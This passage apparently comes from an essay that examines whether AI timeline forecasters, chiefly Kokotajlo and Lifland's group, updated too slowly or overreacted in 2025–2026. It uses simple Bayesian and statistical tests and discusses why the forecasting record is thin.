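Some of the postponement in 2025 did not require bad news. If AGI has the same chance of arriving every month, the median stays the same distance away, so nine months without AGI move the median date nine months later. Kokotajlo's median moved about two and a half years later between April 2025 and January 2026, so the passing of time could explain at most about a third of the change.

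The directions of Kokotajlo's revisions are only weak evidence that he takes in news too slowly. If we treat the different milestones as one series, he moved the date later three times and then sooner three times. Runs like this suggest slow updating, because a correct forecaster's last revision shouldn't predict the next one. But there are only five pairs of consecutive revisions. In four of them both revisions went the same way, and coin tosses would produce at least four such pairs 19 percent of the time.

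We can't regress the forecast errors on the revisions because we don't have the outcomes. If we provisionally assume that the November forecast is right and use it instead, the 2025 and 2026 revisions look like opposite errors. In 2025 the group moved its dates later, but the November forecast put them much earlier, so the postponements look like overreaction to a slow period. In April and August 2026 the group moved its dates earlier, and in November it moved them earlier again, so the April and August revisions look like underreaction.

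The movement test is also inconclusive. Suppose Kokotajlo's chance of AGI by the end of 2027 was 50 percent in early 2025, fell to 20 percent around the turn of the year and has returned to 50. (The 20 and the second 50 are assumptions.) Movement would be $0.09+0.09=0.18$, with no fall in uncertainty. That pattern suggests overreaction, but on a single path it is well within what a rational forecaster would produce. The test also can't detect excess movement in the November revision of the 50 percent forecast for a superhuman researcher before 2029, because for any single move that starts at 50 percent, movement exactly equals the fall in uncertainty, however rash the move is.

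Kokotajlo and Lifland had good reasons to change their minds in November. A result that a forecast gave less than a 4 percent chance should cause a large revision if it is true. A major update doesn't have to mean the forecaster made a mistake earlier, because even well-calibrated forecasters see their 4 percent events happen one time in 25. Mowshowitz, who had already expected fast progress and made only minor changes, goes too far in arguing that it does. The August forecasts were also not unusually cautious, since the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress only 1.15- to 1.3-fold in 2026.

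The harder question is how far to trust METR's estimate. Suppose METR would report a speed-up of this size half the time if it were real, and 5 percent of the time if the true figure were much lower. Someone who starts at 4 percent should then believe the report with a probability of only

$$\frac{0.04\times0.5}{0.04\times0.5+0.96\times0.05}\approx29\%.$$

Someone who starts at 15 percent should reach about 64 percent. So if the group had believed its model's 4 percent, it should have stayed doubtful of METR's result. The group could reasonably trust the report more if it had always suspected the model was wrong, and Lifland in particular had long adjusted his forecasts away from the model's output for that reason.

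Lifland and colleagues used several methods. Their model gives a median of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher, assuming the 1.7-fold speed-up. Extending the recent pace gives July or September 2027, and extending staff reports of productivity gives mid-2028. But these methods all rely on data from Anthropic, so their rough agreement is weaker support than it appears. If METR's overall ratio is 1.3, which METR considers possible, most of these dates will be too early for the same reason.

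The November revision is therefore the one that looks most like an overreaction, though that isn't proven. Overall, the revisions look more like learning from noisy evidence than reacting to headlines. The group explained its reasons each time, revised in both directions, and moved its medians far less than a naive reading of each new model release would have justified.

### Why the record is thin

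The tests need many independent outcomes, and AI forecasting has few. When reasoning models arrived in late 2024, scores in mathematics, programming and science rose together, so everyone who had expected slow progress was wrong on all of them at once. If the errors in $n$ forecasts all correlate with one another at $\rho$, they give as much information about the average error as

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

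independent forecasts. With 20 forecasts and a correlation of 0.5, that is fewer than two. The record since 2021 may thus amount to one or two big surprises that many people shared. A few years of slow progress could make the same forecasters look too optimistic.

Most forecasters also chose to take part. The AI Digest recruited mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, and three-quarters of its respondents gave more than a 10 percent chance that advanced AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. We can infer little from their views about how an ordinary investor or official would have forecast. The choice of questions matters too, because benchmarks that are difficult but not hopeless for current AI leave plenty of room for results to exceed forecasts.

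Some forecasters have reasons to bias their forecasts. Company leaders can attract investment by promising rapid progress, or avoid regulation by playing down the dangers. The AI Futures Project calls for a pause in frontier development, and short timelines make that call more urgent. Its members say in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they may have chosen parameters that confirmed their existing views, although they tried to choose them before looking at the results. Tournament prizes for accuracy reduce this problem, but only for questions that resolve soon.

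The hypothesis is that people who follow AI forecast benchmark scores too low while growth is steep, and that they overreact to single results. The evidence for the first part is stronger than for the second, which hardly anyone has published the data to test. LEAP questions the same people repeatedly, so it could provide that data if it released each person's probabilities for fixed events along with the medians.
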